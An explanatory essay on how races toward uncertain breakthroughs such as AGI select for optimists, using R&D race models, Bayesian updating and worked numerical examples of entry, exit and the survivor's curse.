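# How races toward uncertain breakthroughs select for optimists

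## What does it mean to race toward a goal that may be out of reach?

In an innovation race, several firms, laboratories or governments spend money on the same invention, and the first to get it takes most of the reward. In some races nobody knows beforehand whether the invention can be built. In the mid-1980s, teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe set out to build "fifth-generation" computers, which would rely on massive parallelism (very many processors working at once). They had given up by the early 1990s because the few machines they produced failed commercially (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010, *Competitive experimentation with private information*).

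Anyone who considers entering such a race has to judge whether the goal is achievable, and those who think it unlikely mostly stay out or leave early. The people still racing therefore tend to be more optimistic than the full group that considered entering. This is a selection effect, a difference between a group and the wider population that comes from who joins or stays, without anyone changing their mind. A journalist who polls the racers and reports the average as expert opinion leaves out everyone who considered the project and stayed out or left.

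The main current example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. Fortune (2025) put investment in hardware and energy for it at hundreds of billions of dollars. Experts disagree about whether AGI already exists, is a few years away, or can't be reached with current methods. Many of the shortest forecasts come from the people building it.

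### The basic race

The standard model of such contests goes back to *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi 1991), in which racers do not know how fast success tends to come. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna 2019) uses an especially simple version. The goal is either feasible or infeasible, and if it is infeasible no amount of effort helps. A racer pays a flow cost of c per year for as long as it stays in. If the goal is feasible, success arrives at a rate λ per year, so the chance of success in a short time dt is λ dt, and the chance of having succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). The first to succeed takes a prize b and the others get nothing. (In Awaya and Krishna's version, the prize is a patent that yields a profit m every year forever, which is worth m/r today at an interest rate r, so b = m/r.) A racer who quits cannot come back.

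Write p for the racer's feasibility belief, the probability it gives to the goal being achievable at all by the route it is pursuing. Staying in for another instant dt costs c dt. It brings in the prize with probability p × λ dt, which is worth pλb dt. The two are equal when pλb = c, or

p* = c / (λb).

This p* is the break-even belief. A racer should stay in the race if its belief is above p* and leave if its belief is below, unless it expects to learn something useful by watching a rival a little longer.

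Suppose racing costs $1 million a year, the prize is worth $50 million, and the success rate is 0.2 a year if the goal is feasible. A lone racer pursuing a feasible goal would then wait five years on average, with a 63% chance of succeeding within that time. The expected gain from a year of racing is roughly $10 million (0.2 × $50 million) multiplied by the probability that the goal is feasible, so racing breaks even when that probability is 10%. Someone who thinks the probability is 30% expects to gain $3 million a year and should race, while someone who thinks it is 5% expects to gain only $500,000, less than the cost, and should not.

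The bar for entry is low enough that a person can think the project will probably fail and still be right to join. But the most doubtful people stay out. Suppose five people put feasibility at 2%, 5%, 8%, 20% and 40%, for an average of 15%. If only the last two join, the average among the racers is 30%, though nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake in arithmetic.

How strongly entry selects for optimists depends on the prize and the cost. If the prize rises tenfold, to 500, the break-even belief drops to 1%, so all five people join and there is no selection at entry. If the cost triples instead, the break-even belief rises to 30%, and only the person at 40% joins. A race with a huge prize and modest costs should therefore attract many doubters, at least at the start, while a field of optimists is more likely in an expensive race.

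The formula leaves out rivals because, in Awaya and Krishna's model, two racers never succeed at exactly the same instant. A rival's success ends your costs along with your chances, so the possibility of it doesn't change the trade-off you face at each moment you are still in the race. Rivals matter through their effect on p, the belief that the goal is feasible. Two teams failing for a year is stronger evidence against feasibility than one team failing for a year, so p falls further. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) also let firms choose how hard to work, and firms that grow more pessimistic cut their research budgets and possibly exit.

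### Four things to be optimistic about

An optimist here is someone whose estimate is more favourable than that of others with similar evidence. A racer may be optimistic that the goal is feasible, that it is near, that they are better placed than their rivals, or that success will be safe. Much of the argument over whether racers are "too optimistic" conflates these beliefs, which have little to do with each other.

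In the numerical case, a goal can easily be feasible but far off. If the success rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02, a feasible goal takes fifty years on average, and the break-even belief rises to 1. Even a person who is certain that the goal can be reached would then only break even by racing for it.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a goal is out of reach or just difficult, because failure is ambiguous. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can spend resources to think up new approaches to a problem. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard. When an approach yields nothing, it may be flawed, or the problem may be hard and need more time. One of Wu's examples is a computer scientist trying to build AGI without knowing which model architecture to use or at what scale general intelligence might appear. The best policy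 in the model alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, whereas a solver who knows the problem's difficulty never returns to them.

This is why a belief about feasibility has to specify a route. In the basic race there is one project, good or bad, and a long enough run of failures makes everyone quit. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) describes a searcher with infinitely many possible projects, who becomes more hopeful about the unexplored ones as they grow more pessimistic about the current one, and who never stops searching. The difference matters when interpreting a survey of 475 AI researchers, which Live Science covered in 2025 in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. In the survey, 76% thought that scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. This was pessimism about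 one method, though people often took it as pessimism about AGI itself. A respondent could have held this view while expecting another method to work within the decade.

The finish line also has to be the same for everyone. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A month later, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was two to three years away (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). They disagree partly because they define AGI differently, so Brockman is not obviously the more optimistic of the two. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work" (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*), whereas Hassabis's definition requires the full range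 of human cognition as well as original thought.

A firm can be optimistic about its own position in a race without being unusually optimistic about the project. Moscarini and Squintani split a firm's success rate into the promise of the project, which is common to all racers, and the firm's own efficiency at research. Two firms can agree about the project while each thinks it is the more efficient. *Rational Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Uhlig, 2026) explains why experience might not correct this. In its example, two firms consider entering a market, and long records of similar contests show that one firm in each pair is good, with an 80% chance (say) of low production costs, while the other has a 20% chance. The records are anonymous, so they never show which firm is which, and each firm can believe that it is the good one without contradicting the data. Both then enter more readily than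 they would if they agreed that the odds were even, and their average profits are lower. An outsider knows that they cannot both be right but has no better way than they do of telling which one is wrong.

Safety is the exception, because the basic model has no term for it. The prize b is what the winner receives, and it leaves out harm to other people unless the winner chooses to count it. A racer can therefore be optimistic about feasibility and timing but worried about the result. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had said by March 2025 that AGI could come as early as 2026. In late 2026 he was publishing essays under the title "We Must Pace the Frontier", the second of which, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), laid out what AI legislation should include. Pessimism about safety can also go with doubts about everything else, so knowing someone's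 view on timing does not settle their view on danger.

### Optimism is not yet overconfidence

Optimists expect more than other people do, but they are overconfident only if they expect more than the facts support, and sometimes their forecasts are the more accurate ones. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events), the general public and AI experts had all underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies had overestimated it, but only slightly.

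*The Trouble With Overconfidence*, by Moore and Healy, separates three errors that psychologists call "overconfidence." Overestimation is overrating your own past or future performance, as when a student who got three answers right on a ten-question quiz believes she got five. Overplacement is overrating yourself relative to others, as when a student thinks she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% certain contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

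Only overplacement corresponds closely to one of the four kinds of optimism, the belief that one is better placed than rivals. Overprecision can accompany pessimism as well as optimism. A sceptic who gives a technology a 0.1% chance on thin evidence may be as overprecise as a founder who gives it 99%, but the sceptic will not enter the race, so studies of entrants will miss them.

The errors can even run in opposite directions in the same person. Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their own performance on hard tasks yet believe they did worse than others, and that the reverse happens on easy tasks. They explain this without assuming vanity. People have imperfect information about their own results and worse information about everyone else's, so they shift their estimates toward what they expected beforehand, and shift their estimates of others more. A student who expected to score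 five on a quiz, but found it very hard and got two, might guess three for herself and four for the rest of the class, overestimating her own score by a point while ranking herself below average.

Building something that nobody has built is a hard task. If the quiz result carries over, which is far from certain, the typical person considering such a project would overestimate the chance of success but underestimate how they compare with their rivals. The founder of popular legend is more confident of beating rivals. Selection might explain part of the difference, since people who rank themselves below their rivals have less reason to enter.

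### Why two people looking at the same race disagree

Two brothers are thinking of buying the same used car. One drove it yesterday and heard the gearbox grinding, while the other has only seen photographs. The noise is a private signal, which is evidence that one person has and the other can only infer from his behavior. Their disagreement about the car should end if the first brother mentions the noise, and it should shrink even if he says nothing and walks away from what looks like a bargain.

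Now suppose that both brothers drove the car, heard the noise and read the service history. One still thinks that old cars generally hold up, and the other thinks they generally don't. They have differing priors, meaning that they started from different views and still disagree when each knows everything the other knows. So the hopeful brother learns nothing new when he sees the other walk away.

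With private signals added to the numerical race, two firms each start with a 10% belief that the goal is feasible and run a private test that is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a good result raises one firm's belief to about 31%, and a bad result lowers the other's to about 3%. If the break-even belief is 10%, the first firm enters and the second stays out. If the first firm then learned of the second's result, the two results would cancel out and its belief would return to 10%, leaving no expected gain from racing. If the gap between 31% and 3% had instead come from different priors, the first firm could learn all of its rival's reasoning and carry on as before.

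There is no agreement on how much real disagreement belongs under each heading. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), describe Robert Aumann's theorem that people who start from the same priors and are mutually aware of each other's opinions cannot knowingly disagree. Another person's opinion reflects what that person knows, so it should influence yours. On this view, a disagreement that survives years of open argument is a sign that people have different priors or give each other too little credit. Most economic models assume that everyone has the same priors. Morris (2008), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let each person have their own tastes but not their own probabilities, given that the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each individual.

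Research races make the question harder to settle because racers have good reason to hide what they know. Moscarini and Squintani cite a survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories in which firms typically relied on secrecy and a head start to protect the profits from their inventions. A firm that presses on where a well-informed competitor has held back may be as reckless as it looks from outside, but Awaya and Krishna point out that a firm reasoning correctly from a favourable private signal would do the same.

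## Why do the pessimists leave first?

The sorting continues after entry. Each month without a success is evidence that the goal may be out of reach, so racers start to drop out. If they all face similar costs and a similar prize, those who joined with the most doubt will leave first.

Suppose the racers disagree only because they have different priors, so none of them learns anything from a rival's opinion or exit. Suppose also that they all learn from failure, and at the same speed.

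### How failure lowers belief

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so someone who thinks the goal has a 60% chance of being feasible puts the odds at 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. To update the odds, you multiply them by the probability of seeing the evidence if the goal is feasible, divided by the probability of seeing it if the goal is infeasible.

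The evidence here is that nobody has succeeded yet. If the goal is feasible, n racers working independently all get through t years without success with probability e^(−nλt). If the goal is infeasible, they all fail for certain. So after t years

odds now = starting odds × e^(−nλt),

or, taking logarithms,

log odds now = starting log odds − nλt.

The log odds therefore fall linearly, by nλ a year, where n is the number of active racers. Rivals are included because their failures are as informative as your own. Awaya and Krishna use the two-firm version.

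The term nλt is the same for everyone, so the order from most to least optimistic never changes. Someone who starts with double a rival's odds will still have double the rival's odds five years later, when both are much more pessimistic.

Each racer quits when their belief reaches the break-even belief p*. There is no point in hanging on below p* in the hope of better news, because the only good news in this simple race is a success, and that ends it. If the number of racers stays constant, a racer who starts at p₀ quits after

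T = (log odds of p₀ − log odds of p*) / (nλ) years.

We call the numerator the racer's margin. The racer with the smallest margin leaves first. If p* is the same for everyone, that is the racer who started with the lowest belief.

This reasoning comes from Choi and from Malueg and Tsutsui, but the firms in their models all hold the same belief, so none is more pessimistic than the others. If firms instead start from different priors, the more pessimistic ones leave first.

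### Five candidates for one race

The earlier race costs $1 million a year and has a $50 million prize and a success rate of 0.2, so the break-even belief is 10%, or −2.20 in log odds. Five people consider entering.

| Candidate | Starting belief | Starting log odds | Margin | Quits after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 60% | 0.41 | 2.60 | 7.4 years |
| Boris | 40% | −0.41 | 1.79 | 3.4 years |
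| Chen | 25% | −1.10 | 1.10 | 1.6 years |
| Dora | 15% | −1.73 | 0.46 | 0.6 years |
| Emil | 8% | −2.44 | none | never enters |

Emil is below the break-even belief and stays out. The other four enter, and their log odds fall by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 a year. Dora uses up her margin of 0.46 in about seven months and leaves. With three racers left, the log odds fall by 0.6 a year, and Chen uses up the rest of his margin in another 1.1 years. With two left, they fall by 0.4 a year, and Boris gives up 1.7 years later. Ana's log odds then fall by only 0.2 a year, and she carries on alone for another four years.

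Here is how the field changes if nobody succeeds:

| Time | Still racing | Their average belief at the start | Their average belief now | Average belief now, all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| After Dora quits | 3 | 42% | 32% | 22% |
| After Chen quits | 2 | 50% | 26% | 14% |
| After Boris quits | 1 | 60% | 20% | 8% |

As the race goes on, the people left in it are increasingly those who were most convinced at the start, though each is less convinced than before. By the time Boris leaves, Ana's estimate has fallen from 60% to 20%. She might seem realistic to a visitor, and she would admit that the project will probably fail. But her estimate is still two and a half times the average of the five candidates, because the others have been losing hope too. Racers can therefore become more cautious every year while their views move further, in relative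 terms, from those of the people who left or never joined.

Each departure also slows the learning, because fewer racers are left to produce evidence. Four racers took seven months to produce the failures that made Dora quit, and Ana alone would need 2.3 years to produce as many. This is partly why the last optimist stays so long. Ana gives up after 7.4 years, but she would have given up after 3.3 if the other three had kept going.

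The four racers put in a total of 13 years of work and $13 million, exactly what Ana would have put in if she had raced alone from the start. In a race that fails, the most optimistic racer's margin determines the total effort, and the others affect only how quickly the work is done and who pays for it. Moscarini and Squintani find something similar in a two-firm example. When the firms share their information about the project, their combined time in the race depends on the costs and efficiency of the firm that quits last, not the one that quits first.

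Disagreement about feasibility makes the race longer and means it takes more work, but it also makes success more likely if the goal is feasible. Suppose all five candidates had put feasibility at 30%, the same average as before. All of them would enter, their log odds would fall by 1.0 a year, and they would all quit after 16 months, having put in less than seven years of work in total. If the goal were feasible, the chance that somebody reached it before the race ended would be 74%, compared with 93% when Ana is in the race.

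Leaving early also makes pessimists less likely to win. If the goal is feasible, Ana has a 37% chance of reaching it first and Dora has 9%, though they are equally good at research, because Ana stays in the race longer. The winners of such races would tend to be optimists even if optimism didn't improve anyone's work.

A crowd that shares one belief can give up very fast. Fifty racers who all started at 30% would quit after seven weeks. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* considers the extreme case, in which entry is free and unlimited. So many firms join that after a moment without success they all conclude the goal is impossible and quit. With a fixed number of firms that can vary their effort, adding rivals makes each firm work harder at any given level of belief, as Malueg and Tsutsui found, but it also makes belief drop faster. Hussain shows that extra rivals raise each firm's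 effort early in the race and lower it later.

### Is the most optimistic racer always the last to leave?

In the basic race, pessimists leave first if everyone has the same costs and prize. Narayanan (2022), in *Social learning via actions in bandit environments*, tests the idea in a more complicated setting. People with different, publicly known priors choose in each period between a risky option and a safe one that pays nothing. They can see the others' choices but not the others' results, and one person's success doesn't reduce what anyone else can gain.

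Narayanan proves that nobody outlasts the most optimistic person in equilibria where people keep trying until they become pessimistic enough and then stop for good. Suppose someone did. She started with a lower belief and has had more failures, so her belief must now be lower than the optimist's. With everyone else gone, neither has a strategic reason to stay. If one more try is worth it for her, it must also be worth it for the optimist, who therefore should not have stopped.

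The others don't always quit in order of pessimism. In one of Narayanan's examples, the optimist tries for three periods, the second most optimistic person for one, and the most pessimistic for two. The pessimist stays longer because quitting would reveal that she has only failed. That would make the optimist stop sooner, and the pessimist wants to keep learning from the optimist's attempts.

This motive disappears when only the first to succeed gets paid, because a rival's success is then no use to you. Who stays should therefore depend more on how optimistic they are in a winner-take-all race than in a field where everyone can profit from the same discovery, such as restaurants trying a new cuisine.

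Narayanan also considers what happens if people can sign contracts before they start. The most optimistic person buys everyone else out, because she values the project more than they do. The doubters then leave on the first day with the money she paid them. Narayanan suggests that this may be why established firms buy startups in their field, though that would require the established firm to be more optimistic than the startup.

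### When something other than belief decides who stays

The five candidates differed only in their beliefs. Real racers also differ in their costs, prizes and abilities, so each has their own break-even belief. The order in which they leave depends on how far each racer's belief is above their break-even belief.

Fairly ordinary differences in cost can stop the pessimists from leaving first. If Ana had to pay $2 million a year instead of $1 million, her break-even belief would rise to 20% and her margin would shrink to 1.79, the same as Boris's, even though she believes 60% and he believes 40%. If she had to pay $5 million a year, her break-even belief would be 50%, and she would quit after six months, slightly before Dora. An observer who ranked the competitors' optimism by how long they stayed would then wrongly conclude that Ana was the most sceptical.

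Moscarini and Squintani prove a result of this kind for two firms that share all their information. The firm with lower costs relative to its prize and a higher success rate stays longer. Differences in belief can't explain the order of exit, because both firms start with the same beliefs and see the same evidence.

Staying in a race also means giving up whatever else a racer could be doing. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) study two players who share a risky project but have different safe alternatives. When the alternatives differ enough, there is an equilibrium in which the player with the better one experiments less. They offer this as a reason why innovations often come from startups rather than market leaders. A startup may therefore persist because its founders are optimistic, or because they have no profitable business to go back to.

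Racers can also run out of money before they lose hope. If Ana has only $3 million, she leaves after three years, while Boris, who always had more doubts, continues until about 3.7 years. Many racers depend on outside funders, who have trouble judging what they are paying for. Schroth and Szalay's *Cash breeds Success* models a patent race in which investors cannot verify how much effort the firms make.

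Position also matters if racers get better with experience. In *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning* (Lippman and McCardle, 1987), spending on research raises a firm's chance of making the discovery. When two firms are otherwise identical, the leader never drops out, but the follower does if it falls far enough behind. A follower may therefore quit while still convinced that the goal is feasible, because someone else will probably get there first.

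Some doubters do not have to quit. In Hussain's model, firms can shrink their research programmes as far as they like and pay no fixed cost to keep them open. A firm's effort equals its current belief multiplied by the effort it would make if it were certain of feasibility, so it cuts back after failure but never leaves. Exit in Malueg and Tsutsui's model depends on a fixed running cost. Where such costs are small, doubters may reduce their budgets instead of leaving. A one-off entry cost would still keep some doubters from joining. In Hussain's version with this cost, at least two firms will join only if they put the probability of feasibility at or above three times the entry cost divided by the prize. With a $50 million prize and a $5 million entry cost, that threshold is 30%.

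Hussain applies the model to cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, two scientists at the University of Utah, announced that they had apparently produced energy from fusion at room temperature. Laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, most failed, and research dwindled. But a few people, including Peter Hagelstein at MIT, kept working on it for years. Hussain interprets this as a research effort settling at a low, steady level. He cites press reports from 2004 and 2005 as tentative signs that their persistence was producing results, but two decades later that looks premature.

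Differing beliefs seem to fit the history better than Hussain's own model, in which all firms think alike. Under that model, every laboratory should have kept a small programme going, but most left and a few believers stayed.

Slow results can also change who leaves first. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models people who decide one after another whether to invest in a project, when each investment takes a fixed time to produce a result. Anyone who invests today can lose to somebody who invested earlier and is still waiting for a result. The decision to invest therefore depends on the probability that the goal is feasible and that none of the experiments already under way succeeds first.

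Suppose you put feasibility at 20%, but three rivals have been experimenting for two years and none of their results is in yet. If the goal is feasible and the success rate is 0.2 per rival per year, the chance that all their experiments fail is e^(−1.2), or 30%. That cuts your chance of a useful success from 20% to 6%, which is below the break-even level of 10%, so you should stay out. Someone who puts feasibility at only 15% but faces no rivals should go ahead.

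When the delay is long enough, investment in the model comes in waves. It stops while too many results are pending and resumes once the danger of being beaten has passed, even though everyone is more pessimistic by then. Klein and colleagues give the example of the search for planets around other stars. When Didier Queloz began his PhD in 1992, a decade of searching had found nothing, which was discouraging but had also driven away many competitors. With fewer rivals, Queloz did not need to be more hopeful than the people who had stayed away ten years earlier to join the search. In 1995, he and Michel Mayor found the first such planet.

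### When good news brings the doubters in

So far the only news has been failure, but many projects also pass visible milestones, which raise everyone's odds that the goal is feasible. Suppose a demonstration is three times as likely if the goal is feasible as if it is not. Seeing it would triple each candidate's odds. If it came before the race began, Emil's belief would rise from 8% to 21%, and he would enter. The candidates would still be in the same order of optimism, but all of them would now be above the break-even belief.

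Choi pointed out that a rival's milestone is both bad and good news. It means the rival is ahead, which lowers your chance of winning, but it may also be a sign that the project is easier than you thought.

*Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) examines which effect is stronger in a race with two stages. Once either firm completes the first stage, both know for certain that the technology works. Even so, the firm that is behind stays in only if the prize is large. If the prize is small, it gives up because its chance of finishing first is now too low.

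One example is superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry electricity without resistance. In 1986 Johannes Georg Bednorz and Karl Alexander Müller announced that they had found it in a ceramic at 35 kelvin, a higher temperature than physicists had thought possible. At a 1987 conference in New York, another team presented a material that superconducted at around 90 kelvin, and hundreds of scientists then rushed into the field.

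The same thing can happen to the five candidates. Suppose the project has two steps, each with a success rate of 0.2 a year, and Ana proves it feasible by completing the first step after everyone else has left. Even if all four of the others then return and start from the beginning, each can expect to gain about $3.7 million after costs. Their return lowers the average starting belief of the people in the race from 60% back to 30%. If the prize is below $15 million, however, following her isn't worthwhile even for someone who does so alone.

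People who quit may not be able to come back. Dosis and Muthoo let firms leave and return freely, but Moscarini and Squintani assume that firms cannot return, arguing that a firm that abandons a line of research dismisses its team and closes its facilities, and that firms seldom re-enter. In that case, the late arrivals will mostly be newcomers like Emil, who never joined and has nothing to rebuild. Doubters may even plan to join late. Choi noted, in a passage that Dosis and Muthoo quote, that every firm might prefer to let the others enter first, and then join if they do well.

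## Does a rival's exit persuade the optimists to leave too?

When Dora gave up on the five-candidate race, Ana learned nothing from her exit, because they disagreed only in their priors. If Dora had instead left because a private test had come out badly, her exit would be evidence about the goal, and Ana should become more doubtful.

### The survivor's curse

Moscarini and Squintani model a race in which all the disagreement comes from private signals. Two firms compete for one prize. Before they start, each receives a private signal about how promising the project is, and the better its signal, the longer it is willing to stay. After that, each firm sees only whether anyone has won and whether its rival is still racing.

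While the rival is still in the race, a firm can rule out that the rival received one of the worst signals, because it would have left by now. The firm doesn't know which of the remaining signals the rival received, so it averages over them. When the rival quits, the firm can infer the exact signal, which is the worst of those still possible. The firm's confidence in the project drops suddenly. If it was planning to leave soon, it now quits at once and wishes it had left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

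Take the usual race, which costs $1 million a year and has a break-even belief of 10%. Suppose a firm's own signal and the failures so far put the odds of feasibility at 1 to 12, or about 8%. The rival is still racing, which doubles the odds to 1 to 6, or 14%, so the firm stays. Then the rival quits, revealing that its signal was neutral. The odds go back to 1 to 12, and the firm leaves the same day. If the firm had known this all along, it would have left when the odds fell below 1 to 9, almost nine months earlier, and saved about $700,000.

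The firm's reasoning was reasonable, because an active rival is good news on average. Both firms can draw encouragement from each other at the same time. When firms have private signals, an optimist therefore stays in the race longer while a rival remains, and may leave when it exits.

A research race differs from a war of attrition, in which two sides take losses until one of them gives in. In a war of attrition, a rival's persistence is bad news because the more confident side will eventually win. In a research race, the prize goes to whoever succeeds first, and your rival's confidence doesn't make your own experiments fail. You can only take it as a sign that the project is promising. Moscarini and Squintani find that firms therefore stay in much longer than they would in a war of attrition.

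A rival that never joins is even worse news than one that quits just after the start, because the quitter's signal was just good enough for it to enter, while the absent rival's could have been anything worse. Some firms with middling signals will therefore enter but leave immediately if no rival has joined. Moscarini and Squintani think this kind of imitation is very common in real research races.

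The survivor's curse can also make very different firms quit together. If both signals were public, the firm with higher costs would leave first. With private signals, the survivor's belief drops in a single step when its rival leaves. In the example it fell from 14% to 8%, so any break-even belief between those two values would have made the survivor leave that day. With the rest of the example unchanged, a survivor with annual costs of either $0.8 million or $1.4 million would have left on the same date.

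Joint exit happens only when the two signals are fairly close. If the more efficient firm has a much better signal, the less efficient one leaves first, as it would if the signals were public, but it leaves too early. Its rival now knows both signals and carries on, so the quitter can infer that the project was better than it thought. Moscarini and Squintani call this regret the quitter's curse. If the less efficient firm has the much better signal, it can outlast its more efficient rival, which never happens in their model when signals are public.

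Firms could avoid both kinds of regret by sharing what they know. But in an earlier version of the paper, Moscarini and Squintani point out that announcing good news would attract competitors and perhaps imitators. When firms keep good news secret, doubters don't see the evidence that might have changed their minds. They give up early or never join, which makes the sorting by optimism stronger.

### A startup against a better-informed incumbent

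Awaya and Krishna show that the firm with the better evidence can win fewer races than its rival. In their model, an established firm (the incumbent) races a startup. The two have the same costs, prize and success rate, and each receives a private signal that is either good or bad. The only difference is that the incumbent's signal is more often right.

Suppose both firms start with a 30% belief that the goal is feasible, which means odds of 3 to 7. The incumbent's signal is right 75% of the time, and the startup's is right 60% of the time. The startup gets a good signal and the incumbent a bad one. The startup's good signal multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and the incumbent's bad signal divides them by 75/25, or 3. Anyone who knew both signals would put the odds at 1.5 to 7, a belief of about 18%.

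With the same costs and prize as before, the firms would behave as follows if nobody succeeded:

| Incumbent's signal | Startup's signal | Starting belief given both signals | Incumbent leaves after | Startup leaves after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | Bad | 9% | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Bad | Good | 18% | 7.5 months | 2.7 years |
| Good | Bad | 46% | 5.1 years | 5.1 years |
| Good | Good | 66% | 7.1 years | 7.1 years |

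An incumbent with a bad signal starts with a belief of 12.5% and leaves after seven and a half months of failure by both firms, when its belief has fallen to the break-even level of 10%. Staying longer to learn the startup's signal isn't worth the money, because even a startup with a bad signal would take the incumbent's continued presence as good news and wouldn't quit until 5.1 years into the race. By then the incumbent's belief would be below 3% even if the startup's signal had been good.

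The startup gives up much less to get its information. Whichever signal it received, its belief is still above 10% at seven and a half months, so it would be racing then anyway and only has to watch what the incumbent does. If its signal was good, its belief at this point is 33%. That rises to 60% if the incumbent stays and falls to 14% if the incumbent leaves, which is still high enough to justify two more years of racing alone.

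When the incumbent leaves, the confidence of a startup with a bad signal falls from 18% to 7%, and the startup immediately leaves too. In another instance of the survivor's curse, both firms have by then spent seven and a half months on a project that neither would have started if they had pooled their signals.

In three of the four cases, the firms leave together and are equally likely to win. The startup's advantage comes from the other case, in which only its own signal is good. In that case, if the goal is feasible, the startup wins 37% of the time and the incumbent 11%. Over all four cases, the startup wins 41% of races for a feasible goal and the incumbent 37%.

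The advantage is modest here, and it can disappear. If the incumbent's signal were accurate enough, its early exit would drive out even a startup with a good signal, and the firms would do equally well. Awaya and Krishna prove that the equilibrium outcome is unique when the startup knows far less than the incumbent. When the two are almost equally well informed, there can also be an equilibrium with the roles reversed, in which the startup leaves early on a bad signal and the incumbent learns from it.

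Nobody in Awaya and Krishna's model has a psychological bias, but a startup that stays in the race looks overconfident to an outsider who doesn't know it had a good signal. The incumbent can look overconfident too, because it trusts its own evidence so much that it doesn't wait to learn what the startup knows.

But this defence covers only some founders. The startup in the example thinks it will probably fail, and it became much more doubtful when the incumbent left. A founder who stays just as certain of success after a well-informed rival quits is not behaving like this startup.

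It is also unclear how much of real startups' success the model explains. Awaya and Krishna begin with the hard-disk industry, in which only one of the 17 firms active in 1976, IBM's disk-drive division, survived until 1995. But newcomers might also win because an established firm gains less from an invention that replaces its own products, as the economist Kenneth Arrow had argued. Awaya and Krishna cite a study by Igami that attributes about 60% of the turnover between two generations of disk drives to this effect. They leave this effect out of their model to show that a difference in information would be enough by itself.

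### When nobody can see who has left

Awaya and Krishna test their explanation by supposing that firms can't see their rivals exit. This is realistic in some industries. Drug companies have to register their trials, but *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, a 2022 paper on firms that investigate whether a technology is feasible, assumes that a company may not notice a competitor's unannounced exit.

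If exits are hidden, neither firm can learn from the other, and the better-informed firm, the incumbent, now has the higher expected profit. In the numerical example, an incumbent with a bad signal still leaves after seven and a half months. A startup with a good signal doesn't see the exit and races for 5.2 years, when it would otherwise have stopped after 2.7. Ignoring interest, hiding exits lowers the startup's expected profit from $3.7 million to $3.1 million and raises the incumbent's from $3.6 million to $3.9 million, so the startup was ahead only because it could watch the incumbent.

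In the version with visible exits, the startup earns more than the incumbent, but each firm's expected profit still rises with the accuracy of its own signal. Awaya and Krishna consider an incumbent that replaces its experienced researchers with new PhDs who have no idea whether the project is feasible, hoping to become the firm that learns from its rival. They show that this would lower the incumbent's profit.

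A planner who knew both signals and wanted to maximise the firms' joint profit would run both firms until the pooled belief fell to 10% and then stop them together. The firms do exactly this when the incumbent's signal is good. When only the startup's signal is good, they do as much total work as the planner would choose and have the same 48% chance of reaching a feasible goal, but they tend to reach it later because the startup does the last part alone. When both signals are bad, the planner would never start, while the firms race for seven and a half months. Competition therefore gives a somewhat higher chance of success than the planner would choose, but the extra chance isn't worth its cost.

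### Telling private signals from differing priors

The startup's belief is 33% when the incumbent leaves. If the startup thinks the incumbent had seen bad evidence, its belief drops to 14% and it stays for two more years. If it thinks the incumbent had no evidence of its own and was just more pessimistic from the start, its belief remains at 33% and it carries on alone for another seven and a half years.

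The startup stays in both cases, so we can tell why the firms disagreed only by looking at how far it cuts back its plans. If they disagreed because of private signals, an optimist should take a rival's exit as bad news, even if she doesn't leave too. But if they had different priors, the exit gives her no reason to become less optimistic. She may even race for longer, because her belief falls more slowly when fewer teams are trying and failing.

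Across a whole industry, private signals should therefore make exits bunch together, while differing priors should spread them out. Moscarini and Squintani suggest that when firms with different costs and abilities abandon a line of research at the same time, this is evidence that they held private information. They also treat it as a sign of private information when two similar firms quit at very different times, but that inference works only if everyone has the same prior, as in their model. Ana and Boris left four years apart even though they had identical costs and no private information.

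Joint exits are more useful evidence, but they can have other causes. The teams building fifth-generation computers gave up at around the same time, after their machines had publicly failed in the market. Awaya and Krishna mention a new kind of television display that Sony was developing in competition with a joint venture of Canon and Toshiba. Sony publicly abandoned the display in 2009, and other firms soon followed. They may have inferred something from Sony's decision, or all the firms may have been reacting to the same market.

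Firms can also leave together because they fear what success would bring. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt all of them. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. One firm's exit could then lead the others to leave, even if none of them became more doubtful that the technology can be built.

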